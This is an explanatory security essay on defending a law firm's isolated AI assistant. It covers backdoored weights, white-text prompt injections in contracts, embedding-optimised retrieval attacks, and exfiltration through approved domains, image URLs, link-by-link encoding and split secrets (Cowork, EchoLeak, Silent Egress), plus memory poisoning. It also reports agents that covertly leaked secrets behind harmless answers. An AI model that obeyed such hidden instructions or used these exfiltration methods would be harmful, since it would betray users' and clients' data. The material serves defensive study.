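Loading a malicious model file can run an attacker's code. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and their labels.

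Attackers can also get in through the software that runs the model. They may send a request that exploits a flaw in the inference server, such as one of those Shi and colleagues counted in vLLM. They can also take over a third-party package that the server depends on and add malicious code to its next update.

Isolation limits the damage in all of these cases. Suppose the law firm loads a model file containing malicious code. The code runs inside the virtual machine, where it can read the search index, the weights and any current questions. The firewall blocks unlisted destinations, so the code can't connect to the attacker's server. It also can't reach the lawyers' laptops unless it finds a way through the permitted connections. It may still get small secrets out through an approved channel.

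The firm can do better by opening each new model file in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection or client data. Staff can convert the weights there to a numbers-only format, check the result and copy only the converted file into the node. For packages, the firm can follow the rule Thiergart and colleagues set for their enclaves and run only code it has tested and signed. A signature shows that someone approved the code, but the reviewer may have missed something.

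| What enters | What it can do | What isolation limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model file with code in it | Run the attacker's program when loaded | Access to other machines and outside addresses | Access to data inside the node |
| A request that exploits a server flaw | Take over the inference server | The same | The same, including other users' questions |
| A compromised package | Run whenever the server uses it | The same | The same, until staff remove the package |
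| Backdoored weights | Give wrong answers on a trigger | Misuse of tools the node doesn't have | The wrong answers |

### Why a verified model can still be unsound

Converting the file doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights. Suppose someone trained the firm's model to add sixty days to the notice period whenever a contract names a certain supplier. The model runs the same program on the same hardware as an untampered one. It makes no forbidden system calls and contacts no outside address, so the sandbox and firewall don't block it, and the lawyer receives the wrong notice period as an ordinary answer.

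Testing may also miss the backdoor. If that supplier's name appears in one question out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 typical questions has about a 1% chance of including it. Further training may not remove the backdoor, according to the research cited by NIST. The firm could even introduce one by accident if it trains the model on incoming mail, because strangers write some of that mail.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold outside data separately until both software and a person have checked it. They concede that the best available detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and list the problem as an open question. For important dates, the firm could put the same question to a second model from an unrelated developer. The two models are unlikely to share a backdoor, so if their answers differed, the lawyer would have a reason to check the contract itself.

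Attestation can't rule out a backdoor, because it only checks that fingerprints match the ones the firm recorded. If the attestation report covers the weights, it can show that the node loaded exactly the file the firm approved. The firm has to arrange for the weights to be included, since they are often a separate file that the node loads after its software has started. The check would then detect a model swapped later, but it would pass a file that the supplier had backdoored before the firm recorded the fingerprint.

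An old version can also pass the check. Forough and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to return a protected machine to an earlier snapshot, so that it looks correct but works from outdated data. If the firm discovers a backdoor and replaces the model, it also has to remove the old model's fingerprint from its approved list. Otherwise the office server would still release the index key to a node running the bad model.

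## Why do instructions hidden in retrieved data pass through isolation?

One sentence that an attacker adds to a contract can be enough to give the lawyer a wrong notice period, even if the model has no backdoor. The sentence reaches the model because the firm built the node to read contracts.

Suppose the supplier emails the firm an amendment to the supply contract and hides its white text, which tells the assistant to answer ninety days instead of thirty, inside the termination clause. The amendment then makes its way through the node:

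1. The mail server accepts the message, because the firm needs mail from the other side of a contract. The malware scanner searches the attachment for harmful code and finds only text.
2. The ingestion program extracts the words and drops the formatting, so the white line becomes ordinary text in the search index. Its sandbox allows it to read attachments and write to the index, and it does nothing else.
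3. A lawyer asks when the client can leave the contract. The question comes from a permitted laptop, and the search returns the termination clause because that passage answers it.
4. The control program adds the clause to the model's input. In a confidential virtual machine, attestation still passes because the approved software is running, and the processor encrypts the hidden line along with everything else.
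5. The model answers "ninety days". As with a backdoored model, the sandbox and firewall have nothing to block, and the answer goes to the lawyer's laptop.

Instructions hidden in retrieved data can pass through isolation without any control failing, because each control checks where data comes from, where it goes or which program handles it, and none checks the instructions in the text. Anthropic likewise distinguishes auditing a connector from auditing the data it retrieves. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a project's README file containing hostile instructions. If those instructions lead to a tool call, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

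Filtering instructions out of incoming documents would not help a law firm much, because contracts are full of instructions. A genuine amendment may well include an instruction to disregard clause 14 and apply a ninety-day period from now on. The assistant has to treat that instruction as a fact about the contract, but ignore a very similar one addressed to the assistant.

### Why the remedy for databases doesn't carry over

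The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that this problem may never be completely fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar.

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. This is called SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately. The database never interprets the text in that slot as a command.

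A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives the instructions and the contract in the same text and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark which part is data, or train the model to prioritize certain instructions. David C describes these methods as overlaying a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They make attacks harder but don't rule them out. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even weaker, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

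David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. The law firm's assistant can open client files and send mail from the firm's address. The supplier can do neither, but it can write text that the assistant reads. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority each request carries. David C argues that a language model stays confusable whatever they do, so organisations have to limit the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

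The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in the same month, OpenAI conceded the problem may never be fully solved.

The fact that language models work by predicting the next token is good evidence that they aren't guaranteed to ignore instructions hidden in data, but weaker evidence about how often attacks succeed. A model that only predicts tokens could still learn to treat marked text differently, and most models do ignore most crude injections. Experiments are needed to determine whether they have learned to track where text comes from or only to recognise common attacks.

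### Text that sounds like the user

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by looking inside the models. Developers wrap each part of a model's input in markers that assign it a role: system instructions, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or tool output. Retrieved documents normally count as tool output, which the model should use as information but not obey.

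The researchers took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in each of the five kinds of marker. They recorded the model's internal activations and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from them which marker was present. Because the text was identical in every case, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For each token t it gives a probability such as

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

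where hₜ is the model's internal state at that token.

The researchers then ran the probes on text from 200 real conversations, using four open models. The style of the text influenced the scores far more than the markers did. User-style text inside tool markers scored 76–88% for Userness, when it should have scored close to 0% if the markers controlled how a model represents text. Its score as tool output never passed 20%. In a separate conversation about gardening, passages in the style of a model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the right markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when marked as user text.

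To connect this with attacks, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send out a file of secrets. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The probe could measure Userness before the model generated any text.

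Injections also succeeded more often when they included a passage forged in the style of the model's own reasoning. In similar tests, ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on one, while adding the forged reasoning raised success to 56–70%. In chat tests of harmful requests, an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as a plausible one. Rewriting the forgery in a different style while keeping its argument cut its success from 61% to 10%.

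These results explain why the supplier's line can work without any technical trick, as long as it reads like something a lawyer would type. They also suggest that the firm shouldn't rely on a long list of standing instructions, because the internal signal for system text weakened with distance from the start of the input, and extra system markers didn't restore it.

The experiment does not fully support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that current defences work by memorising attack patterns. A framing that raises Userness may also be more persuasive for some other reason, although the link held when they controlled for the role each framing claimed. The probed models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent roles differently. But a firm that runs an open model on a single rented server probably uses one of about that size, so the finding applies fairly directly to the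 law firm.

### Will the search return the planted text?

A common objection is that the model never reads the hidden instructions. It reads only the few passages that the search returns, and a stranger's email would have to rank above thousands of relevant documents to be among them.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that hidden instructions fail when attackers do nothing to get them retrieved. They planted a bare command in 11 standard document collections, and no ordinary query retrieved it. Many earlier demonstrations had avoided this problem, for example by having the user ask about the latest email.

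The search in these systems uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's, five of them in these tests. Chang and colleagues therefore put a short prefix x in front of the malicious text D and chose it to maximise

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ‖ D)),

where q is the expected question, E is the embedding model and sim is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction. Their program draws 5,000 random prefixes of ten tokens and scores each one. It keeps the best fifth, makes their tokens more likely in the next draw, and repeats this 30 times. The attacker needs paid access to the embedding model but doesn't need to see its inner workings or the other documents. One prefix costs about $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage's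 embedding model.

With five to ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five results almost every time on seven of the 11 collections. On two harder collections, it took about 15 tokens to reach the top five more than 80% of the time. Collection size made no visible difference, and one of the hardest collections and one of the easiest both held millions of documents. The attack failed mostly where several clean documents already matched the question closely. Eight embedding models, including commercial ones, were all vulnerable on the financial collection used to compare them.

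The researchers also tried the attack on a real mailbox from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. They wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might plausibly ask and planted one email for each. The search returned the planted email nearly every time, even though the agents often reworded the question first.

Agents that retrieved the hidden instructions didn't always follow them. A single GPT-4o agent ran the attacker's script in only 2–4% of runs and gave the attacker's chosen answer in 2–16%. When several GPT-4o agents worked together, they ran a script that stole login keys in 72–80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest the rate was higher because the agent that ran the code received it from another agent and never saw the suspicious email.

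The attacker has to guess the user's question and have a good idea which embedding model the target uses. A prefix made with one small open model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although prefixes made with OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 74% across the models tested. The researchers didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use another model to re-rank the results, and both are common. A determined attacker got around the three defenses they did test, which were rewording the user's question, filtering out unnatural text and masking random tokens.

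The supplier doesn't need any of this, because the lawyer is asking about the amendment itself, whereas Chang and colleagues' bare command had nothing to do with the questions. The supplier only has to put the white text in the same passage as the termination clause, and any search good enough to be useful will retrieve them together.

### How often current models obey

The best models now resist most known attacks. The security company Gray Swan runs widely used tests of this resistance. Anthropic reports that, on Gray Swan's older benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single strong attacks succeeded against that earlier model, as did 63% of attackers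 who had 100 attempts.

Anthropic has since dropped the older benchmark because its models scored too well for it to distinguish between them. The replacement builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports attack success rates against that model of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, and the rate for Luna, a less capable version, was 43.9% within 15 attempts. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has an interest in the result, although outside organisations helped to build the test.

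A fixed list of attacks can make a model look more secure than it is, so Anthropic also used attackers that improve with practice. In coding tasks, they had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A filter that inspects text before the model acts on it reduced that number to four.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. When professional testers attacked Opus 5 through a web browser without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 11 of 129 scenarios. With filters on both the incoming text and the outgoing tool calls, no attempts succeeded. Zero out of 129 is impressive but still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios, and attackers will eventually write attacks that the testers didn't think of. The result therefore doesn't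 establish that Anthropic has solved the problem for browsers, as The Decoder suggested it might have.

Cheaper models can be less resistant to hidden instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, though it nearly matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers. Longer office tasks may also be harder to protect. PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built on such tasks, has the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor is a security vendor and benefits if customers are worried.

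The law firm can't apply Claude's figures to its own node because it can't install Claude there. It has to test the model it runs, with the documents and tools it uses, and it should vary the wording. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) show how much wording can matter. They gave an agent a secret token, told it to send the token only to one trusted address, and had it read a web page written by an attacker.

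GPT-4o refused all ten obvious kinds of attack. The researchers then rewrote the page to present the token as a routine part of the job, either a checksum that every summary needed or a configuration value. GPT-4o sent it out in all 20 trials of each version. Deleting the instruction to keep the token secret hardly changed the results, which suggests that the model did not treat the reworded request as a disclosure. In another test, the attack failed when the page called the token a credential but worked when the page called it a signature. That fits Ye and colleagues' view that models react to familiar warning words.

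An attacker who tried three of Rahman and Kim's wordings of the checksum trick would succeed about 96% of the time. That figure is based on only five wordings of one of the two strongest tricks, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Thirteen new tricks written from scratch all failed. GPT-4o also dates from May 2024, each test consisted of a single decision, and the public ChatGPT service resisted all 48 valid attempts. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of the success rate against a 2026 model, but it does show that a model's resistance to obvious attacks is little indication of whether it will resist reworded ones. The firm would overlook this if it tested its assistant only with "ignore previous instructions".

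### What a small rate adds up to

A rate of 0.1% sounds safe, but the assistant reads a lot of text. If each hostile document succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose the firm's 100 lawyers each ask 20 questions a day and every question retrieves five passages. The model then reads 10,000 passages a day. If one in 10,000 is hostile, it reads one hostile passage a day and reaches 1,000 in about four years of working days. The same document can count many times, because the poisoned amendment stays in the index and each retrieval is another chance for the attack to succeed.

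But real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured success rates after several attempts with the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
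| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 10% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | Anthropic |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, though rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7. The likely reason is that attacks on a model tend to succeed repeatedly in a few situations and fail in the rest. Adaptive attackers made 200 attempts on Opus 5 in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was roughly 7.5%. If every attempt had a 0.54% chance of success, each scenario would have a 66% chance of at least one success, but only one of the 14 had any.

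For the law firm, the 63% figure could therefore be too high or too low. If 1,000 hostile emails all use the same wording and the model reliably resists it, the last 999 add almost nothing to the risk. If the firm's setup resembles the one weak scenario, a few dozen attempts may be enough for one to succeed.

A formula with a fixed p also leaves out the attacker's ability to choose the wording. Anthropic says its tests favor the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection with each attempt. This is reassuring for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. But if the law firm runs an open model, the supplier can download the same model, test a thousand wordings on its own computer, and send the firm only the one that works.

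## What can hidden instructions do inside a node with restricted exits?

A hidden instruction that the assistant obeys can steal the law firm's files only if the files have a way out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions for this kind of theft:

- The model reads content that an attacker can write.
- The model can reach private data.
- The model can send information to a place where the attacker can see it.

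Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that the only safe course is to remove one of the conditions. The law firm's assistant meets all three, since it reads strangers' mail, searches client contracts and sends mail. The firm could keep outside documents or client files out of the index, but either would leave the lawyers with little to ask about. Isolation can limit the private data the assistant can reach, for example by giving a node only one client's files, but it mainly restricts what the assistant can send out.

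Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers found this weakness in commercial products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit. But exits can be hard to spot. When a program loads an image from a website, the site's owner can see the address it requested, and that address can contain a client's name. A link in an answer is also an exit if the lawyer clicks on it.

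### Theft through an approved address

In January 2026, Anthropic released its desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, as a research preview. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how an attacker could steal a user's files:

1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploads a Word document found online. It poses as a "skill", a file that teaches the assistant how to do a task, and contains hidden instructions in tiny white type.
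3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the new skill.
4. The hidden text tells Cowork to upload the largest file to Anthropic's own file service, and supplies the key to the attacker's Anthropic account.
5. The file arrives in that account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork never asked the user to approve any of this. Its virtual machine blocked almost all outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's, because the product needs them to work. According to Anthropic, the proxy let the file through, as it was supposed to, because the destination was on the allowlist.

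PromptArmor first demonstrated the theft on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records the same way after reading a malicious guide to connecting software, so switching to a better model would not have been enough to prevent it.

Anthropic's post lists the case among risks the company missed, but PromptArmor writes that a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, had already reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. If so, Anthropic probably missed how much more the weakness would matter in a product that opens people's own folders.

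Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants access to every function at that address. The entry for its own service was meant to let Cowork reach the model, but it also allowed uploads to any account. The law firm could make the same mistake with backups. If it allows the node to contact a cloud storage service whose customers all share one address, a hijacked tool can save the client's files to the supplier's storage instead of the firm's.

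Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its service and accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests with the attacker's key are rejected. The proxy also blocks one way to make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

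Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an attacker who gained full control of the machine could presumably tamper with it. But the fix should stop PromptArmor's attack, in which the hidden text only made Cowork run an ordinary upload command. Anthropic also observes that its standard isolation software held, while the proxy it had written itself failed. The fix is also software Anthropic wrote, so it needs the same scrutiny.

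Other companies have also approved addresses that could be used to send data out. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes two examples from 2025. The default list in Google's Antigravity coding tool included a website where anyone can record incoming requests. Salesforce's list still contained an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive customer data.

An attacker can get data out using only permitted addresses, by encoding the data in which ones the model visits. Claude's web tool refused addresses that the model had made up, but it would follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. With 26 links per page, each visit reveals one letter, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so a ten-letter name takes ten visits.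 Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

### Leaks that don't appear in the answer

A lawyer who reads the assistant's answer may see no sign of a theft. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with an agent that can make web requests.

The researchers, who work at eBay, used qwen2.5:7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their agent automatically fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned and added it to the model's input, which also held a secret such as a password for an online service. They asked the agent to summarise a page that contained an instruction to send the secret to their server. They varied where the instruction was on the page, whether the link was direct or redirected, and whether the agent should send the secret whole or in four pieces.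 They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent sent a request to the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the paper's abstract gives about 89%). In 95% of those 423 runs, the final answer looked harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed the leak. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. At least one request reached the server in 77% of the split runs, compared with 99% of the runs in which the agent was told to send the secret whole. But the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26% of the split runs, compared with 97% of the whole-secret runs. A filter that checks requests one at a time can therefore miss a secret that it would recognise in full. In the law firm's case, a client's name, a price and a date would each look harmless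 in a separate request.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around text from the web | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
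| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |

The allowlist's perfect score follows almost by definition, because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. The result is still useful because it shows that the block held while the agent tried to leak the secret every time. The rules against suspicious addresses are less convincing. They blocked addresses containing words such as "collect", which also appears in the address of the paper's sample attack. A real attacker could choose a different word.

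Filters that inspected the content of requests also let nothing through, but the results are hard to interpret. With one filter, which looked for random-seeming text, the agent made no attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text while the filter was on, though it isn't clear how the model would have known about the filter.

They also caution that a sandbox helps little when the tool's purpose is to access the web. A research assistant has to visit sites nobody could list in advance, and a request that steals data looks like any other visit. Asking the user to approve every request would undo much of the benefit of automation, and most users can't tell a genuine connection test from a fake one. Even a strict allowlist can fail if an attacker breaks into a listed site or finds a page there that redirects visitors elsewhere. The law firm avoids most of this problem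 because its assistant doesn't need the web. If the lawyers wanted it to look up case law, the firm could add one legal database to the allowlist after checking what other services are available at that address.

The 88% figure is a poor guide to current commercial products. The test used a small model with minimal standing instructions, and the secret was already in its input. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any.

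More recent evidence, however, suggests that the best models can resist such attacks. Willison's posts describe a July 2026 test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier decides which actions need approval. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's setup instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-looking package that sends out the data itself. The network limit would still matter against that attack, even if the model resisted every direct request to leak data.

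### EchoLeak and the browser outside the node

If the law firm bought its assistant as a managed cloud service, the provider would control most of the exits. The EchoLeak exploit of 2025 targeted one such service, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the attack, which the security company Aim Security discovered:

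1. The attacker writes an email whose instructions appear to address the human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection doesn't flag it. The email covers many office topics, which makes Copilot's search likely to return part of it.
2. An employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves that part along with the company's own documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive information into the address of an image in its answer. A second filter should remove outside links, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
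4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved domains, but one of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. The service passes the address, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

The email also tells Copilot not to mention it. The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's input, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files. As in the Cowork case, the data left through a service on the vendor's own approved domain.

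Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full repair on Microsoft's servers to May, before Aim published its findings in June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on them. But Ravia notes that, as far as Aim knew, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the theft before the repair. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

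Reddy and Gujral expect that strict limits on what the browser may load would stop the automatic leak, and that labels on outside text would not. Their assessment agrees with the results in *Silent Egress*, but it is theoretical, since they did not reproduce the attack.

A customer of a managed service may be unable to see the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in an email made the feature search the user's inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. The request came from the service's servers, so the customer's browser and computers might have no record of it.

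EchoLeak matters even to a firm that runs its own node, because the attack's last step took place in the user's browser. A client's name could leak from the law firm despite a perfect firewall around its node if a lawyer's laptop loads images from outside addresses when it displays an answer. The firm can prevent this by displaying answers as plain text.

### What is left with no network exit

Suppose the law firm now air-gaps the node and gives it a local screen that shows only plain text. A hidden instruction can no longer send files to the supplier over the network, but it can still do harm inside the node.

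OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a less drastic measure, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables several features that could send data out. Willison welcomes it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. But OpenAI warns that instructions in an uploaded file can still cause an incorrect answer, and it doesn't guarantee that the setting prevents every leak.

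For the law firm, an incorrect answer could do more harm than a leaked file. Suppose the lawyer asks on 15 November whether the client can leave the supply contract before the end of the year. With thirty days' notice, the contract could end on 15 December. But the supplier's white text makes the assistant answer ninety days, which would mean 13 February, so the lawyer tells the client it is too late. The client stays in the contract, as the supplier wanted, even though the supplier received no information.

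The assistant can also save drafts in client folders, so a hidden instruction can make it alter files there, for example by lowering the compensation limit in a draft amendment or overwriting a lawyer's notes. Anthropic accepts that a hijacked Cowork could damage anything in the folder the user has shared. Cowork's option to allow edits but not deletions may help less than it appears to, because overwriting a whole file has much the same effect as deleting it unless the firm keeps earlier versions.

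Shortcuts between folders are another weak point. Anthropic cautions that software must find out where a shortcut leads before checking whether the assistant may use it. Otherwise, a shortcut in one client's folder could let the assistant change another client's files.

Hidden instructions can also waste the node's computing time. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, an instruction to produce a 60,000-token analysis before answering would occupy it for 20 minutes and delay answers to the other lawyers' questions. A cap on the length of each answer would limit the wasted time.

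PromptArmor found that after Claude tried to read a text file labelled as a PDF, every later message in that conversation produced an error. PromptArmor thinks a hidden instruction could probably make the assistant create and then read such a file, but its report describes only the error. The lawyer could get around this error by starting a new conversation.

### Instructions saved for later

Starting a new conversation doesn't remove a hidden instruction that has reached the assistant's memory. Many assistants keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save a false fact or an instruction, which it then reads in later sessions.

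Companies already try to use hidden instructions for advertising. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) describes website buttons that offer to summarise a page but also tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These are counts of attempts, so they don't show how often an assistant complied. The prompts also arrived through a user's click rather than a retrieved document. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* points out that saved entries can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects, including health and finance.

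Suppose the law firm lets its assistant keep notes about each supplier. The assistant reads the poisoned amendment and saves a note that this supplier's contracts always require ninety days' notice. A lawyer later discovers the white text and deletes the amendment from the index, but nobody checks the notes. In the spring, another lawyer asks about a different contract with the same supplier, and the assistant gives the wrong notice period again, even though the search log for that question lists only genuine documents.

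Anthropic expects this problem to grow because agents are keeping more material between sessions, including project instructions and the working files of long tasks. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, so any notes the assistant saved earlier remain when a user switches it on.

A saved instruction can also stay in the assistant's notes until an exit is available. If the firm replaces the air-gapped node with a connected one and copies the old notes across, an instruction to forward the client's files could take effect months after the supplier sent it. The firm should therefore treat the notes as untrusted documents when it moves them, even though its own assistant wrote them.

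### Output that somebody carries out

Even without a network, people take the assistant's work out of the node to use it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a theft that depended on the user opening a message. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for office tasks, normally needs approval to send email or chat messages, but it could send them to its own user without approval.

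PromptArmor hid instructions in a skill file and asked the assistant for a summary of the week's work. The assistant sent the user a Teams message containing images from an outside website. The image addresses included passwordless download links for the user's files. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker. If the user had scheduled the summary to run every week, the theft could have happened again.

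The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor confirmed that it also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. Five trials with one file are weak evidence of a general success rate. The assistant is also supposed to follow a skill file, so an attack through a stranger's email might work less often.

The law firm could recreate this exit when staff copy a finished draft from the air-gapped node onto a portable drive and open it on an ordinary laptop. If a hidden instruction made the assistant include an image from an outside address, the laptop may request the image and send the supplier whatever the address contains. A link would also work if somebody clicked on it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a link carried data from the user's inbox in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed that flaw in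 July 2024.

The supplier may not need the laptop to contact its server. The firm and the supplier exchange drafts during negotiations, so the supplier could hide an instruction for the assistant to add the lowest price the client would accept to the next draft, in white text. The lawyer would then email the price to the supplier along with the draft. Converting drafts to plain text before they leave the node would remove the images and make white text visible, but it would not reveal information that the assistant had encoded in its choice of words.

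Another program can also carry the output out of the node. Suppose the firm has a second assistant on its ordinary network that reads finished drafts, enters deadlines in the calendar and emails clients. If the first assistant copied an instruction into a draft, that instruction would reach a model with a network connection. Anthropic warns that the risk increases if one agent trusts another's output more than it would trust a raw document. The second assistant might ignore an instruction in the supplier's email but obey the same instruction in a draft because the draft came from the firm's own node.

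## Can isolation inside the application contain hidden instructions?

The law firm can also put a boundary inside the assistant, so that the part that uses tools never receives strangers' text. A separate part reads that text and has no power to act. Both parts can run on the same machine, because the boundary works by limiting what information each part receives.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that once a model has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. David C recommends a similar rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a firm wouldn't let a supplier send mail from the firm's address, so a model reading the supplier's email shouldn't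 be able to either.

These designs assume that the reading model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction. They try to make its obedience harmless.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them. If a lawyer asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

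1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the lawyer, and the controller fills in the text.

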